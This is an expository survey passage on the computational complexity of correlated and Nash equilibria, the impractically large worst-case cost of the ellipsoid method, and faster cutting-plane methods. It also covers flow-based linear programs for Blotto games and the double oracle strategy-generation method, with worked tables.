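Strategy sets can also be continuous. In a concave game, each player chooses a point from a convex set, and the player's payoff is a concave function of that point when the other players' choices are fixed. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) found in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that correlated equilibria of concave games can be as hard to compute as Nash equilibria.

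Their proof uses a two-player imitation game. Player 1 wants to be as close as possible to player 2's point, and player 2 wants to be as close as possible to f(x), where x is player 1's point and f is a given function. In a Nash equilibrium with pure strategies, both players choose a fixed point of f. In a correlated equilibrium, player 1's best choice is the average of the points that the mediator may have recommended to player 2, and player 2's best choice is the average of the possible values of f(x). Every point recommended to player 1 is therefore an average of values of f at points recommended to player 1. A finite set with this property is called a fixed set. For f(x) = 1 − x, the set {0, 1} is a fixed set because f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0, but the only fixed point is 1/2.

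Anagnostides and colleagues proved that small fixed sets are no easier to find than fixed points. The idea is simplest for cycles. Consider a slowed version of the function f, which moves each point x only a small fraction of the way towards f(x). The points in a short cycle of the slowed function are close together, so f moves them all by nearly the same amount. The movements around a cycle sum to zero, so each of them is close to zero, and every point is nearly a fixed point of f. The proof for general fixed sets has to run the function at several speeds at once.

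The theorem is that for every exponent C there is an exponent c such that finding a d⁻ᶜ-correlated equilibrium with at most d^C outcomes is PPAD-hard, where d is the dimension of the strategy sets. This holds even for two players with quadratic payoffs. The limit on outcomes matters because repeatedly applying f yields an ε-approximate fixed set with about 1/ε points.

Restricting the deviations helps in concave games too. If a polynomial number of coefficients describes every function in Φ, computing an ε-approximate Φ-equilibrium takes time polynomial in 1/ε. For quadratic payoffs, the time is polynomial in log(1/ε), as in the linear case. Anagnostides and colleagues prove a hardness result for general concave payoffs when ε is exponentially small, so the log(1/ε) running time probably does not extend to those payoffs.

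They also prove PPAD-hardness for some games with linear payoffs, where each strategy set is a polytope given by explicit inequalities. Game trees are a special case of such games, but hardness for the general class does not imply hardness for game trees. In November 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues listed the complexity of normal-form correlated equilibria in game trees as open. Two groups had shown in 2023 that an ε-correlated equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time for any fixed ε, but their running times are exponential in 1/ε. None of these works gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in 1/ε, let alone in log(1/ε), or proves that such an algorithm is impossible.

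## Why the guaranteed running time is so large

The ellipsoid method's guaranteed running time is polynomial but can still be far too long, because it is the product of three quantities that all grow with the number of variables n: the number of cuts, the arithmetic per cut and the number of digits in each number.

### Cuts and arithmetic

By the volume argument, the method needs at most 2n(n + 1) · ln(R/r) cuts, where R is the radius of the starting ball and r is the radius of a ball inside the feasible set. With 1,000 variables and R/r = 10⁶, this bound is about 28 million cuts, because each cut shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by only about 0.05%.

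Every cut changes the matrix B, which has a million entries when n is 1,000. Bland and colleagues estimate that a numerically stable update takes about 2n² operations, or two million here, so the whole run takes about 55 trillion operations. The table repeats this calculation for other sizes, again with R/r = 10⁶, assuming a computer that performs ten billion operations per second.

| Variables | Cuts | Operations per cut | Time |
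|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 280,000 | 20,000 | 0.6 seconds |
| 1,000 | 28 million | 2 million | 1.5 hours |
| 10,000 | 2.8 billion | 200 million | 1.8 years |
| 1,000,000 | 28 trillion | 2 trillion | 175 million years |

Ten times as many variables mean 10,000 times as much work, because the number of cuts and the work per cut both grow with n². A security game with a hundred targets belongs in the first row of the table, and a poker game with a million realization weights belongs in the last. Gács and Lovász combined a linear program with its dual to find exact optima. For a program with 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints, this doubles the number of variables to 2,000 and multiplies the work by sixteen.

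The table leaves out the separation oracle. At one millisecond per call, 28 million calls take almost eight hours. If the oracle checks a list of m constraints, each call takes about 2mn operations, more than the matrix update when m is larger than n. In the lecture slides *Linear Programming III*, Wayne gives a total of order mn³L operations for the ellipsoid method, where L is the length of the input, and n³L for an interior-point method, a later kind of algorithm that moves through the inside of the feasible region. Wayne calls the ellipsoid theorem "a theoretical result" and tells readers not to implement it.

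When one run of the method is nested inside another, their limits on the number of cuts multiply. In the Blotto game with 30 troops and 20 battlefields, the main program has 621 variables, so its limit is almost 11 million cuts if R/r is 10⁶. Each membership test is another run with 621 variables and the same limit, so the inner runs could make 10¹⁴ cuts in all, and their matrix updates alone would take about 280 years.

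### Precision

These estimates assume ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps 53 significant binary digits. Khachiyan's proof needs far more, because the coordinates can be as large as 2^L while the differences that matter are tiny. He kept 23L binary digits before the point and 38nL after it.

For a system of ten inequalities in ten unknowns, with every coefficient equal to 0, 1 or −1, L is 230 in the encoding that Bland and colleagues use. This is the smallest value possible for a system of this size. The ellipsoid's center and matrix contain 110 numbers, each with 5,290 binary digits before the point and 87,400 after it. Together they fill about 1.3 megabytes, although the system itself fits in 460 bits.

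A person could attempt this problem on paper, but the limit on the number of cuts, 6n(n + 1)L, is 151,800 for this system. Multiplying two numbers of this length by the schoolbook method takes about two million machine multiplications. If each update needs a hundred long multiplications, the run could take about 30 trillion machine multiplications.

With ordinary precision, the method takes much less computation, but the proof no longer applies. Rounding can move an ellipsoid so that it excludes some solutions. It can also make the quantity aᵀBa, whose square root the update needs, zero or negative. Bland and colleagues warned that this will almost always happen eventually if a program applies the textbook formula for B directly. They recommended storing B as a product of simpler matrices, which keeps aᵀBa positive but does not restore Khachiyan's guarantee. They concluded that no reasonable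 implementation of the method was likely to be polynomial. Even for the network design problem, which has few variables and an easy oracle, they judged the required precision to be orders of magnitude beyond what anyone would maintain.

The usual protection against rounding errors is to make every ellipsoid slightly too large. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver did this by replacing the expansion factor n²/(n² − 1) with 1 + 3/(2n²). This roughly halves the progress per cut, since each cut now multiplies the volume by about e^(−1/(4n)) instead of e^(−1/(2n)).

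### The bound for correlated equilibria

The exact algorithm for correlated equilibria has a much larger bound, because its proof cannot assume a convenient R/r. Jiang and Leyton-Brown let N be the sum of the squared numbers of actions, so that each player contributes one variable for every ordered pair of their actions. With u as the largest payoff, their starting ball has radius u^(5N³). The method stops when the volume is below u^(−7N⁵) times that of a ball of radius 1. Each cut reduces the volume at least by a factor of e^(−1/(5N)), so the number of cuts is at most

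5N · (5N⁴ + 7N⁵) · ln u.

In the game of chicken, N is 8 and u is 5. The starting radius has 1,790 decimal digits, and the bound is about 16 million cuts. Only four of the eight variables matter, since the other four describe switching from an action to itself.

| Game | N | Largest payoff | Bound on cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 8 | 5 | 1.6 × 10⁷ |
| Thirty drivers, two actions each | 120 | 5 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
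| Ten players, ten actions each | 1,000 | 100 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |

For ten players with ten actions, the bound is about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ · ln u. A computer making a million cuts per second would need five million years for the last row. The starting radius alone would take up four gigabytes in binary.

Jiang and Leyton-Brown remark that better estimates of the starting radius and the stopping volume would lower the bound, and that they only wanted to prove it polynomial. Leaving out the four useless variables in the game of chicken lowers the formula's value from 16 million to about 270,000. Accepting an approximate equilibrium lowers the bound much more. If nobody needs switching weights above a million or a tolerance below a millionth, R/r is roughly 10¹², and the basic bound is about 1,100 cuts for four variables and 55 million for a thousand. Most of the 10²⁰ therefore comes from requiring an exact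 answer in the worst case.

### Why typical runs stay close to the bound

The simplex method has a far worse guarantee than the ellipsoid method. On the linear programs of Klee and Minty, the number of pivots, or moves from corner to corner, grows like 2ⁿ. Researchers later found similar examples for other rules for choosing the next corner, some of them in network flow problems. In practice, however, users find that the number of pivots tends to be proportional to the number of constraints.

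For decades, mathematicians hoped to use geometry to explain why the simplex method performs well in practice. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that any two corners of a polytope are joined by a path whose number of edges is at most a polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints. As Huiberts and Kalai report, OpenAI disproved the conjecture in November 2026. On some polytopes, therefore, every version of the simplex method that starts at the wrong corner must take more than polynomially many steps, so its good performance must depend on the linear programs that people solve in practice. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) still describes the method as a workhorse.

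The ellipsoid method benefits less from easy problems. A central cut, one that passes through the center of the ellipsoid, shrinks the volume by a factor that depends only on n, the number of variables. With 1,000 variables, shrinking the ellipsoid from the volume of a ball of radius R to that of a ball with a radius a million times smaller takes 27.63 million central cuts, and the guaranteed maximum is 27.66 million. A run that has to reach the smaller volume therefore comes within about 0.1% of the maximum, however simple the constraints are.

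A run ends early only if a center lands in the feasible set. In the triangle example, this happened after two cuts, although the guaranteed bound was 23. Optimization runs are less likely to end early, because a feasible center only leads to another cut, this time using the objective. If the program is infeasible, no center can be feasible, so the run cannot end early this way.

Ellipsoid Against Hope, the method for correlated equilibria, always runs on an infeasible program. In the game of chicken, the single inequality w₁ + z₂ ≤ −1 proves the program infeasible. Once the oracle returns this inequality, the cuts already contain an equilibrium, but the method continues until the ellipsoid's volume is small enough. *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games* (2024) uses the same stopping rule for a broader class of games.

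One could periodically pass the cuts found so far to another linear programming solver and stop as soon as they are infeasible. That solver would then establish infeasibility, and the ellipsoids would only determine which constraints to add.

### Deeper cuts

Better cuts are one way to shrink the ellipsoid faster. Besides deep cuts, there are surrogate and parallel cuts. A surrogate cut uses a weighted sum of several constraints, which is valid as long as the weights are nonnegative. A parallel cut uses two constraints that bound the same expression from above and below. In the triangle example, the starting disc has radius 1, and the constraints are x ≤ −1/4, y ≤ −1/4 and x + y ≥ −1. Adding the first two gives the surrogate cut x + y ≤ −1/2, which forms a parallel cut with x + y ≥ −1.

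| Cut | Constraint used | Area of the new ellipse, relative to the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Central | x ≤ 0 | 77% |
| Deep | x ≤ −1/4 | 56% |
| Surrogate | x + y ≤ −1/2 | 47% |
| Parallel | −1 ≤ x + y ≤ −1/2 | 30% |

The surrogate and parallel cuts each lead directly to a feasible center, so one step is enough.

The gains from deeper cuts are much smaller in high dimensions. A cut through the center has depth 0, and one that touches the ellipsoid's edge has depth 1. With 1,000 variables, a cut of depth 0.1 would leave 0.6% of the volume, but a cut of depth 1/n, where n is the number of variables (here 0.001), leaves 99.8%. Bland and colleagues calculated that a cut of depth 1/n is worth four to five central cuts. In their trials the average depth was about 1/n, even with the deepest cuts and several types of surrogate cut. At that depth, the 28 million cuts fall to around six million.

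They also constructed an example in which every cut has exactly this depth. The constraints are xⱼ ≤ 0 and xⱼ ≥ 0 for every j, so the only solution is zero, and the first center has every coordinate equal to 1. Each deep cut multiplies one coordinate by −(n − 1)/(n + 1). With 1,000 variables, it takes 6,908 cuts to bring one coordinate within a millionth of zero, and 6.9 million to do this for all of them. A single parallel cut sets a coordinate to exactly zero and flattens the ellipsoid in that direction, so parallel cuts solve the problem in a thousand steps.

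Parallel cuts require pairs of constraints that bound the same linear expression from above and below. In games, the condition that probabilities add up to one provides such a pair, but the obedience inequalities of a correlated equilibrium usually do not.

The example also shows how the method can fail to detect infeasibility. If x₁₀₀₀ ≥ 1/2 replaces x₁₀₀₀ ≥ 0, the system has no solution, but a program that always chooses the first among equally deep cuts will keep cutting back and forth along x₁ until it reaches Khachiyan's limit on the number of cuts. Without that limit, it would never stop.

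In large games, the deepest cut is hard to find. A best-response oracle returns the constraint with the largest violation aᵀc − β at the center c, whereas the deepest cut maximizes this violation divided by √(aᵀBa). This ratio is not linear in the opponent's strategy, so the dynamic programs and matching algorithms that find best responses do not find deepest cuts. Surrogate cuts need several constraints at once, but the oracle returns only one per call. Finding the best combination of many constraints requires solving a quadratic program, so Donald Goldfarb and Michael Todd, who proposed surrogate cuts in 1980, recommended combining only two.

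### Lost sparsity

Most large linear programs are sparse, meaning that each constraint involves only a few variables. Each equation of the sequence form, for example, involves only a few realization weights. Simplex solvers store and process only the nonzero coefficients.

The ellipsoid method loses the advantage of sparse constraints after a few cuts. Each update subtracts a multiple of (Ba)(Ba)ᵀ from B, which fills in an entry for every pair of variables that the cut involves. If the starting ellipsoid is a ball and the first cut uses x₁ + x₂, the entry for x₁ and x₂ becomes nonzero. If the second cut uses x₂ + x₃, that entry makes the first component of Ba nonzero. The entry for x₁ and x₃ then becomes nonzero too, although no constraint contains both variables. Further cuts that share variables in this way soon make almost every entry of B nonzero.

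For a game tree with a million realization weights, B would have a trillion entries and take up eight terabytes at eight bytes per entry, or four if only half of the symmetric matrix is stored, even though the constraints may have only a few million nonzero coefficients. According to Bland and colleagues, the method can exploit sparsity only when the linear program splits into separate blocks of variables. They concluded that, even with far fewer iterations, the method would remain impractical for large sparse programs. Shor had reached a similar conclusion in 1977 about related methods that store such a matrix. He wrote that beyond 200 to 300 variables, the matrix became too burdensome for the computers of the time, and simpler methods without one were preferable.

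### Methods that need fewer oracle calls

Any method that learns about the feasible set only from a separation oracle needs about n · log₂(R/r) calls in the worst case to locate a cube of width r hidden inside a cube of width R, where n is the number of variables. An adversary can answer each call with a cut that shortens only one side of the remaining box, and always keep the larger part, so each call halves one side at best. Locating the small cube requires halving each of the n sides log₂(R/r) times. For 1,000 variables and R/r = 10⁶, that is about 20,000 calls, compared with 28 million for the ellipsoid method.

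The center-of-gravity method comes close to this limit, with at most about 30,000 calls, but it is not practical. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, describes Pravin Vaidya's 1989 method, which is implementable and needs the optimal number of calls, up to a constant factor.

Vaidya's method keeps some of the past cuts instead of a single ellipsoid. These cuts enclose a region, and a formula gives an ellipsoid around each point in the region that fits inside it. The next query is the volumetric center, the point whose ellipsoid is largest. To keep the list of cuts short, the method computes a leverage score for each cut, which measures its importance relative to the others, and discards cuts with low scores.

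Jiang, Lee and colleagues (2020) compare the main methods with their own faster one in *An Improved Cutting Plane Method for Convex Optimization*. (This is Haotian Jiang, not Albert Xin Jiang, who worked with Leyton-Brown.) In the table, κ stands for nR/r, and ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication, so multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω operations.

| Method | Oracle calls | Other operations |
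|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | n² log κ | n⁴ log κ |
| Approximate center of gravity by random walk | n log κ | n⁷ log κ |
| Vaidya | n log κ | n^(ω+1) log κ |
| Lee, Sidford and Wong (2015) | n log κ | n³ log³ κ |
| Jiang and colleagues | n log κ | n³ log κ |

The ellipsoid method needs the fewest operations per step, about n², but it takes more steps because a single ellipsoid only loosely summarizes all the cuts so far. Vaidya's method recomputes the leverage scores at each step, which takes n^ω operations. Lee, Sidford and Wong estimated the changes in the scores with random projections, but controlling the accumulated error adds a factor of log² κ to the running time. Jiang and colleagues removed this factor by tracking the scores at three levels of accuracy and occasionally recomputing them exactly. Their average step takes order n² operations, the same as an ellipsoid update. They conjecture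 that n³ log κ is the best possible total, since even basic matrix operations take n² time per call.

Some of these savings exist only for enormous matrices. In 2020 the best known upper bound on ω was about 2.373. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a proof from OpenAI, formally checked by computer, that lowers the bound to 2.25. This reduces Vaidya's total to about n^3.25 · log κ. Ordinary numerical software multiplies matrices with simpler methods whose exponent is close to 3. With ω = 3, Vaidya's method takes about n⁴ log κ operations, as many as the ellipsoid method, and saves only oracle calls.

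Making fewer oracle calls matters when each call takes a lot of resources. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) uses the method of Jiang and colleagues for this reason. Its subject is not games but predictive models that change the data they predict, and the aim is to deploy as few models as possible. The analysis counts oracle calls and leaves out the arithmetic. Oracle calls in a game could take similarly large resources if the best-response problem is hard.

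Even with the faster methods, the exact bound for correlated equilibria is impractically large. With Jiang and Leyton-Brown's radii, log κ grows like N⁴. For ten players with ten actions each, n log κ is about 7 × 10¹⁵ · ln u calls, which is 5,000 times fewer than the ellipsoid bound. The 2015 method does worst when log κ is large because its running time contains the cube of log κ. Jiang and colleagues point out that when log κ is proportional to n, as it can be for market equilibria, the 2015 method is slower than Vaidya's by a factor of about n^(4−ω).

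They apply their method to convex-concave games, which generalize zero-sum games. One player chooses x to minimize f(x, y) and the other chooses y to maximize it, where f is convex in x and concave in y. If the players have n and m variables, the method finds an approximate equilibrium in order (n + m)³ log κ operations, plus the time for (n + m) log κ oracle calls.

They used this result to compute prices in a market where n agents trade the goods they own. A convex program for these prices can have n² variables, too many for a cutting-plane method, but rewriting it as a convex-concave game leaves about n. If m is the number of agent–good pairs that matter and U is the largest number in the input, the computation takes on the order of m · n² · log(nU) operations. A 2008 algorithm by Yinyu Ye needed on the order of n⁶ · log(nU). For 100 agents, the factor multiplying log(nU) falls from 10¹²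 to at most 10⁸.

These applications are theorems about running time and do not include timed programs. Most recent theorems about correlated equilibria do not use the faster methods. Zhang and colleagues and *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* still run the ellipsoid method until it establishes infeasibility. Zhang and colleagues state their running time only as a polynomial in the dimension, the number of coefficients per deviation and log(1/ε), so a smaller exponent would not change the theorem.

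The running time of even the best of these methods grows quickly with the number of variables. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) calls cutting-plane methods ideal for high accuracy but notes that the number of iterations grows at least in proportion to the dimension. Large games usually have many variables and need only modest accuracy.

### What operation counts leave open

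The figures above are estimates based on operation counts, and they depend on assumed values of R/r and an assumed computer speed. The bounds for the later methods also omit constant factors, which can be large. The volume argument shows that a run with central cuts needs millions of steps if it has to continue to the end. It does not show how soon a run with sensible starting bounds, deeper cuts and ordinary precision reaches a usable strategy, or how often rounding errors spoil the result.

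Worst-case operation counts also don't show which of two methods is faster in practice. The simplex method has a worse bound than the ellipsoid method on large linear programs, yet it is the one in everyday use. For a security game with a hundred targets, the ellipsoid method's bound comes to less than a second of arithmetic, which gives no reason to reject it. Comparing the methods in such cases requires timing them on the same games.

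## Experiments with the ellipsoid method and with a replacement for it

Mathematicians began running the ellipsoid method on linear programs soon after Khachiyan's 1979 note. They found ways to control rounding errors but not to make the method converge quickly.

### Early tests on linear programs

To control rounding errors, Bland and colleagues recommended writing the ellipsoid's matrix B as LDLᵀ, where L is triangular and D is diagonal, and updating L and D instead of B. A known procedure keeps the entries of D positive, so B always describes an ellipsoid. In *A Numerical Investigation of Ellipsoid Algorithms for Large-Scale Linear Programming* (1980), Gill, Murray and colleagues called the method "super stable" when implemented with this kind of care. Rounding then only makes each ellipsoid slightly too large, which may slow the method but does not stop it. Gill, Murray and colleagues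 also mention that Philip Wolfe of IBM had made 30,000 updates with a similar factorization without numerical trouble.

Speed was the larger problem. Bland and colleagues found that their runs typically converged as slowly as the example they had constructed, but they did not publish the sizes of their test problems or the running times. In their judgment, only Krol and Mirman had reported even mildly encouraging results, and by the spring of 1980 those two were pessimistic as well. Goldfarb and Todd were more hopeful in *Modifications and implementation of the ellipsoid algorithm for linear programming*, expecting their code to finish in a moderate number of iterations on practical problems where the user can supply bounds on the solution.

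Gill and colleagues published problem sizes and running times. They ran several variants of the ellipsoid method on an IBM 370/168 mainframe, using existing linear programs. The five whose sizes they list have 12 to 357 constraints and 79 to 472 variables. They made the task easier by giving the ellipsoid method the optimal objective value in advance, so it only had to find a feasible point. They also loosened the target by 1% and every equality constraint by about 5% in each direction. The simplex method had to solve the original problems exactly.

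| Problem | Constraints | Variables | Ellipsoid variants | Simplex method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARE2B | 99 | 79 | 400 iterations in 4.8 to 5.6 seconds, unsolved | 108 iterations in 2.4 seconds, solved |
| STAIR | 357 | 467 | 1,000 iterations in 53 seconds, unsolved | 537 iterations in 50 seconds, solved |

The total constraint violation usually fell quickly at first, then slowly, and finally hovered around a steady value. The method found a feasible point only in exceptional cases. Gill and colleagues concluded that even the best variant "performs exceedingly poorly". Cuts that combined all violated constraints usually worked much better than cuts from a single constraint. In a large game, a best-response oracle supplies only one constraint per call, so combining constraints would require many more calls.

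These runs did not test the method Khachiyan analyzed. To save memory, Gill and colleagues usually kept only the 20 or 30 most recent updates to the matrix, which removes the guarantee of convergence. The runs were also short. For SHARE2B, one of their starting balls had a radius of 650. With 79 variables and cuts of depth 1/n, shrinking its volume to that of a ball of radius 1 takes about 20,000 cuts, and they made 400. In one test on this problem they kept 200 updates, enough to expect the method to reach a feasible point, but the work still far exceeded what the simplex method needed to solve the original problem exactly.

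### Nonlinear programs

Bland and colleagues thought the method more promising for nonlinear programs, in which the objective or the constraints can be curved. The method needs little information per step. If the center violates a curved constraint, the method needs only the gradient there, the direction in which the constraint function rises fastest, to cut along the flat surface that touches the constraint's contour at the center.

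Joseph Ecker and Michael Kupferschmid developed a code of this kind and described it in *An ellipsoid algorithm for nonlinear programming* (1983). In preliminary tests, the method was competitive with a widely used augmented Lagrangian algorithm, which replaces a constrained problem with a series of unconstrained ones that penalize violations. This result led to a broader comparison of several general-purpose algorithms in *A Computational Comparison of the Ellipsoid Algorithm with Several Nonlinear Programming Algorithms* (1985).

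The original code needed a feasible region with an interior, which equality constraints eliminate. Shah, Mitchell and Kupferschmid removed this restriction in *An Ellipsoid Algorithm for Equality-Constrained Nonlinear Programs*. *Active set strategies in an ellipsoid algorithm for nonlinear programming* (2004) adds a more robust way to restart their algorithm. It also notes that the classical method often works on nonconvex problems, although convergence is guaranteed only for convex ones.

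The tests of the 1980s are now mainly of historical interest because they compared the ellipsoid method with programs of that time. Ecker and Kupferschmid's results do not contradict those of Gill and colleagues, since general-purpose nonlinear codes do not compete with the simplex method on linear programs. Ecker and Kupferschmid also give no running times for the linear programs of large games.

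### Runs on games

Published runs of the ellipsoid method on games are rare. Cox, Juditsky and Nemirovski (2015) report one in *Decomposition Techniques for Bilinear Saddle Point Problems and Variational Inequalities*, on a Blotto-type game in which an attacker and a defender each distribute up to 64 units over eight battlefields. They give 97,082,021,465 pure strategies per player, but that is the number for nine battlefields, and eight give about 12 billion.

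In this game, the payoff on each battlefield is a product f · g, where f depends only on the attacker's units there and g only on the defender's. The expected total payoff therefore depends on only eight averages of f and eight averages of g, which Cox and colleagues used to turn the game into a problem with 16 variables. At each step, a dynamic program finds a best response for each side. At the end, the method assigns weights to the best responses it has collected to form the two players' mixed strategies.

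The run took 1,537 steps and 110 seconds on a laptop. The payoffs that the two strategies guarantee differed by 5 × 10⁻⁹. If the payoffs were of order 1, the volume argument would give a bound of about 10,000 central cuts for this accuracy, far more than the run needed. Updating a 16-by-16 matrix takes about 500 operations, so almost all of the 110 seconds must have gone to other work, presumably the dynamic programs.

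The result shows that the ellipsoid method can be practical when a game with billions of strategies reduces to a few variables. Most Blotto games do not reduce this far. If the larger force simply wins each battlefield, describing the payoffs on one battlefield takes 64 products instead of one. The same approach then needs 1,024 variables, and the bound on the number of cuts is almost 4,000 times as large. Cox and colleagues do not report how long a competing method takes on their game.

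As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a run of Ellipsoid Against Hope, the method for correlated equilibria. Jiang and Leyton-Brown, Farina and Pipis, and Zhang and colleagues all state their results as running-time bounds. Farina and Pipis's bound on the number of oracle calls grows with the seventh power of the number of dual variables, which gives little encouragement to implement the method. A laptop should still be able to test it on a small game such as the thirty-driver game, which has 60 dual variables and a basic bound of about 200,000 cuts for R/r = 10¹².

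### Turning Blotto into a flow problem

For the usual Blotto game with indivisible troops, researchers replaced the ellipsoid method before anyone published a timed run of it. In *Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game*, Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues (2017) called the ellipsoid-based algorithm "practically impossible to run" and replaced its two exponentially large linear programs with one compact program. Behnezhad and colleagues (2022) describe that program in full in the journal version.

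The construction starts from a layered graph. If a commander has n troops and K battlefields, the graph has K + 1 layers, numbered 0 to K, with n + 1 nodes each. Node j in layer i means that the commander has used j troops on the first i battlefields. An edge runs from node j in layer i − 1 to node l in layer i whenever l is at least j, and represents sending l − j troops to battlefield i. Every pure strategy is a path from node 0 in layer 0 to node n in layer K. With three troops and three battlefields, for example, the allocation (0, 1, 2) is the path through nodes 0, 0, 1 and 3.

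A mixed strategy is then one unit of flow through the graph. Each path carries an amount equal to its probability, and the flow on an edge is the total over all the paths that use it. The constraints on a flow are simple:

- One unit leaves the start and one unit reaches the end.
- At every other node, the incoming flow equals the outgoing flow.
- No edge carries a negative amount.

These few conditions rule out impossible marginals, such as a commander with three troops sending 1 or 2 to the first battlefield and 0 or 3 to the second. In the graph, flow that arrives at node 1 after the first battlefield can reach the end only along the edge that sends two troops to the second.

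Every flow of one unit also corresponds to at least one mixed strategy. To find one, the computer picks a path whose edges all carry flow and subtracts the smallest of these amounts from every edge on the path. That amount becomes the probability of the path's allocation. Each round reduces the flow on at least one edge to zero, so the process ends after at most as many rounds as there are edges. The ellipsoid-based algorithm needed the general decomposition theorem of Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver for this step.

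The program must also make sure that the strategy does well against every allocation of the opponent's m troops. Let W(k, t) be the opponent's expected payoff on battlefield k from sending t troops there. This is a linear function of the marginals, and each marginal is a sum of flows. The program adds variables D(k, i) with D(0, i) = 0 and requires

D(k, i) ≥ D(k − 1, j) + W(k, i − j) for every j from 0 to i.

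These inequalities force D(K, m) to be at least the opponent's payoff from the best allocation. The program then requires D(K, m) ≤ −u and maximizes u, the payoff the commander can guarantee. The inequalities encode the dynamic program that the ellipsoid-based algorithm reruns as its oracle for every proposed strategy. Here the solver handles all of the dynamic program's steps at once, as ordinary constraints.

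With K battlefields and at most n troops on each side, the numbers of variables and constraints both grow in proportion to n²K. With 20 battlefields and 30 troops on each side, the graph has 9,920 edges, and each edge is a variable. The ellipsoid-based program has only 621 variables but exponentially many constraints.

The graph also works for several kinds of resources, such as money and staff time in an election campaign. Each node must then record how much of each resource the player has used, so the graph's size grows with n²ᶜK for c kinds of resource. With two kinds and 30 units of each, the graph for 20 battlefields has about 4.9 million edges.

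### A limit on smaller programs

Behnezhad and colleagues also prove that every linear program that describes the strategies needs at least n²K constraints, up to a constant factor, even if it uses additional variables. The proof uses a technique that Mihalis Yannakakis published in 1991.

Consider a table with a row for each edge of the layered graph and a column for each path, where an entry is 1 if the path uses the edge and 0 otherwise. A rectangle is any set of rows combined with any set of columns. Yannakakis showed that a linear program describing the flows needs at least as many constraints as the minimum number of rectangles that together cover every 1 and no 0.

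An edge is long if it sends more than half of the troops to one battlefield. No path can use two long edges, because together they would need more troops than the commander has. A rectangle made only of 1s therefore cannot include the rows of two long edges, so each long edge that lies on a path needs its own rectangle. There are roughly n²K/8 such edges. For K = 20 battlefields and n = 30 troops, that is about 2,200, compared with the 9,920 edge variables in the program. Behnezhad and colleagues extend the bound from all strategies to optimal ones by using a game in which every payoff is zero, so that every strategy is optimal.

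The theorem is about the set of marginals, but the argument for it concerns flows, which contain more information. The payoffs depend only on the marginals, and the argument appears to leave open whether a program that describes only the marginals could be smaller.

### Timings for the compact program

Behnezhad and colleagues solved the compact program with the simplex method on a machine with a dual-core processor and 8 GB of memory. These are six of their 18 timings:

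| Battlefields | Troops on each side | Constraints | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 and 20 | 3,595 | 3.6 seconds |
| 10 | 30 and 30 | 7,320 | 31 seconds |
| 15 | 30 and 30 | 10,265 | 2 minutes 21 seconds |
| 20 | 20 and 20 | 6,535 | 46 seconds |
| 20 | 25 and 30 | 12,595 | 52 seconds |
| 20 | 30 and 30 | 13,210 | 9 minutes 13 seconds |

The constraint counts exclude nonnegativity constraints, which the solver assumes by default. For the largest game, these would add 9,920 constraints for the flows alone.

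The number of constraints does not predict the running time well. The last two games in the table differ by only 5% in constraints, but the one with equal armies takes more than ten times as long. Games with equal armies were also slower in several other cases, perhaps because they have many tied solutions. With 30 troops on each side, going from 10 to 20 battlefields multiplies the time by 18 but less than doubles the number of constraints.

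The program was fast enough for Behnezhad and colleagues to study how payoffs depend on the sizes of the armies when the larger force wins each battlefield. Two cases need no computation. Equal armies have an expected payoff of zero, and a commander with at least (m + 1)K troops against m can win all K battlefields by sending m + 1 to each. Between these extremes, the computed payoffs were close to those Brian Roberson derived in 2006 for divisible troops, especially when there were many troops per battlefield.

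None of the timings is for the ellipsoid method. Behnezhad and colleagues judge it impractical because of the exponentially many constraints, and they quote a textbook by Korte and Vygen that describes the method as "too inefficient to be used in practice". That description is of the method in general, not of its speed on Blotto games. By the operation counts, the nested ellipsoid runs for the largest game could take centuries, but that is a worst-case limit, so dividing it by nine minutes does not give the actual speedup.

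A direct comparison would be possible on small games. With three battlefields and five troops, the ellipsoid-based program has 19 variables. The matrix updates in the nested runs would take about eight seconds at most, assuming R/r = 10⁶ and ten billion operations per second. The same dynamic program could also give a simplex solver one new allocation at a time, which is the idea behind double oracle methods.

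## Solving games by adding strategies as needed

A best-response oracle that supplies cuts to the ellipsoid method can also find strategies for a solver to add to a smaller game. The solver starts with a small part of the full game and enlarges it only when a player has a better strategy outside it. This approach, called strategy generation, has no polynomial-time guarantee, but on many large games it finishes after a few dozen oracle calls.

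### Double oracle

McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the best-known version in 2003, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*. Their example was a robot that must cross a building while an adversary hides sensors in it. The robot's pure strategies are paths, far too many to list, but a shortest-path algorithm quickly finds the best path against any given mixture of sensor placements. Their method, double oracle, starts with one arbitrary pure strategy for each player and repeats three steps:

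1. Solve the restricted game, in which the players may use only the strategies added so far, with an ordinary linear program.
2. For each player, compute a best response in the full game to the opponent's mixed strategy from step 1.
3. If the restricted game already contains both responses, stop. Otherwise, add them and return to step 1.

The table below adds two rows and two columns to the zero-sum game from the first section. Each number is again what the column player pays the row player.

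| | Left | Right | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Row 4** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the method starts with Row 3 and Column 3. For each round, the next table lists the equilibrium of the restricted game, each player's best response in the full game, and the payment each response leads to.

| Round | Row player's strategy | Column player's strategy | Row player's best response | Column player's best response |
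|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Row 3 | Column 3 | Top, 4 | Left, 0 |
| 2 | Top | Left | Top, 3 | Right, 0 |
| 3 | Row 3 (3/4), Top (1/4) | Left (1/4), Right (3/4) | Bottom, 1.75 | Left or Right, 0.75 |
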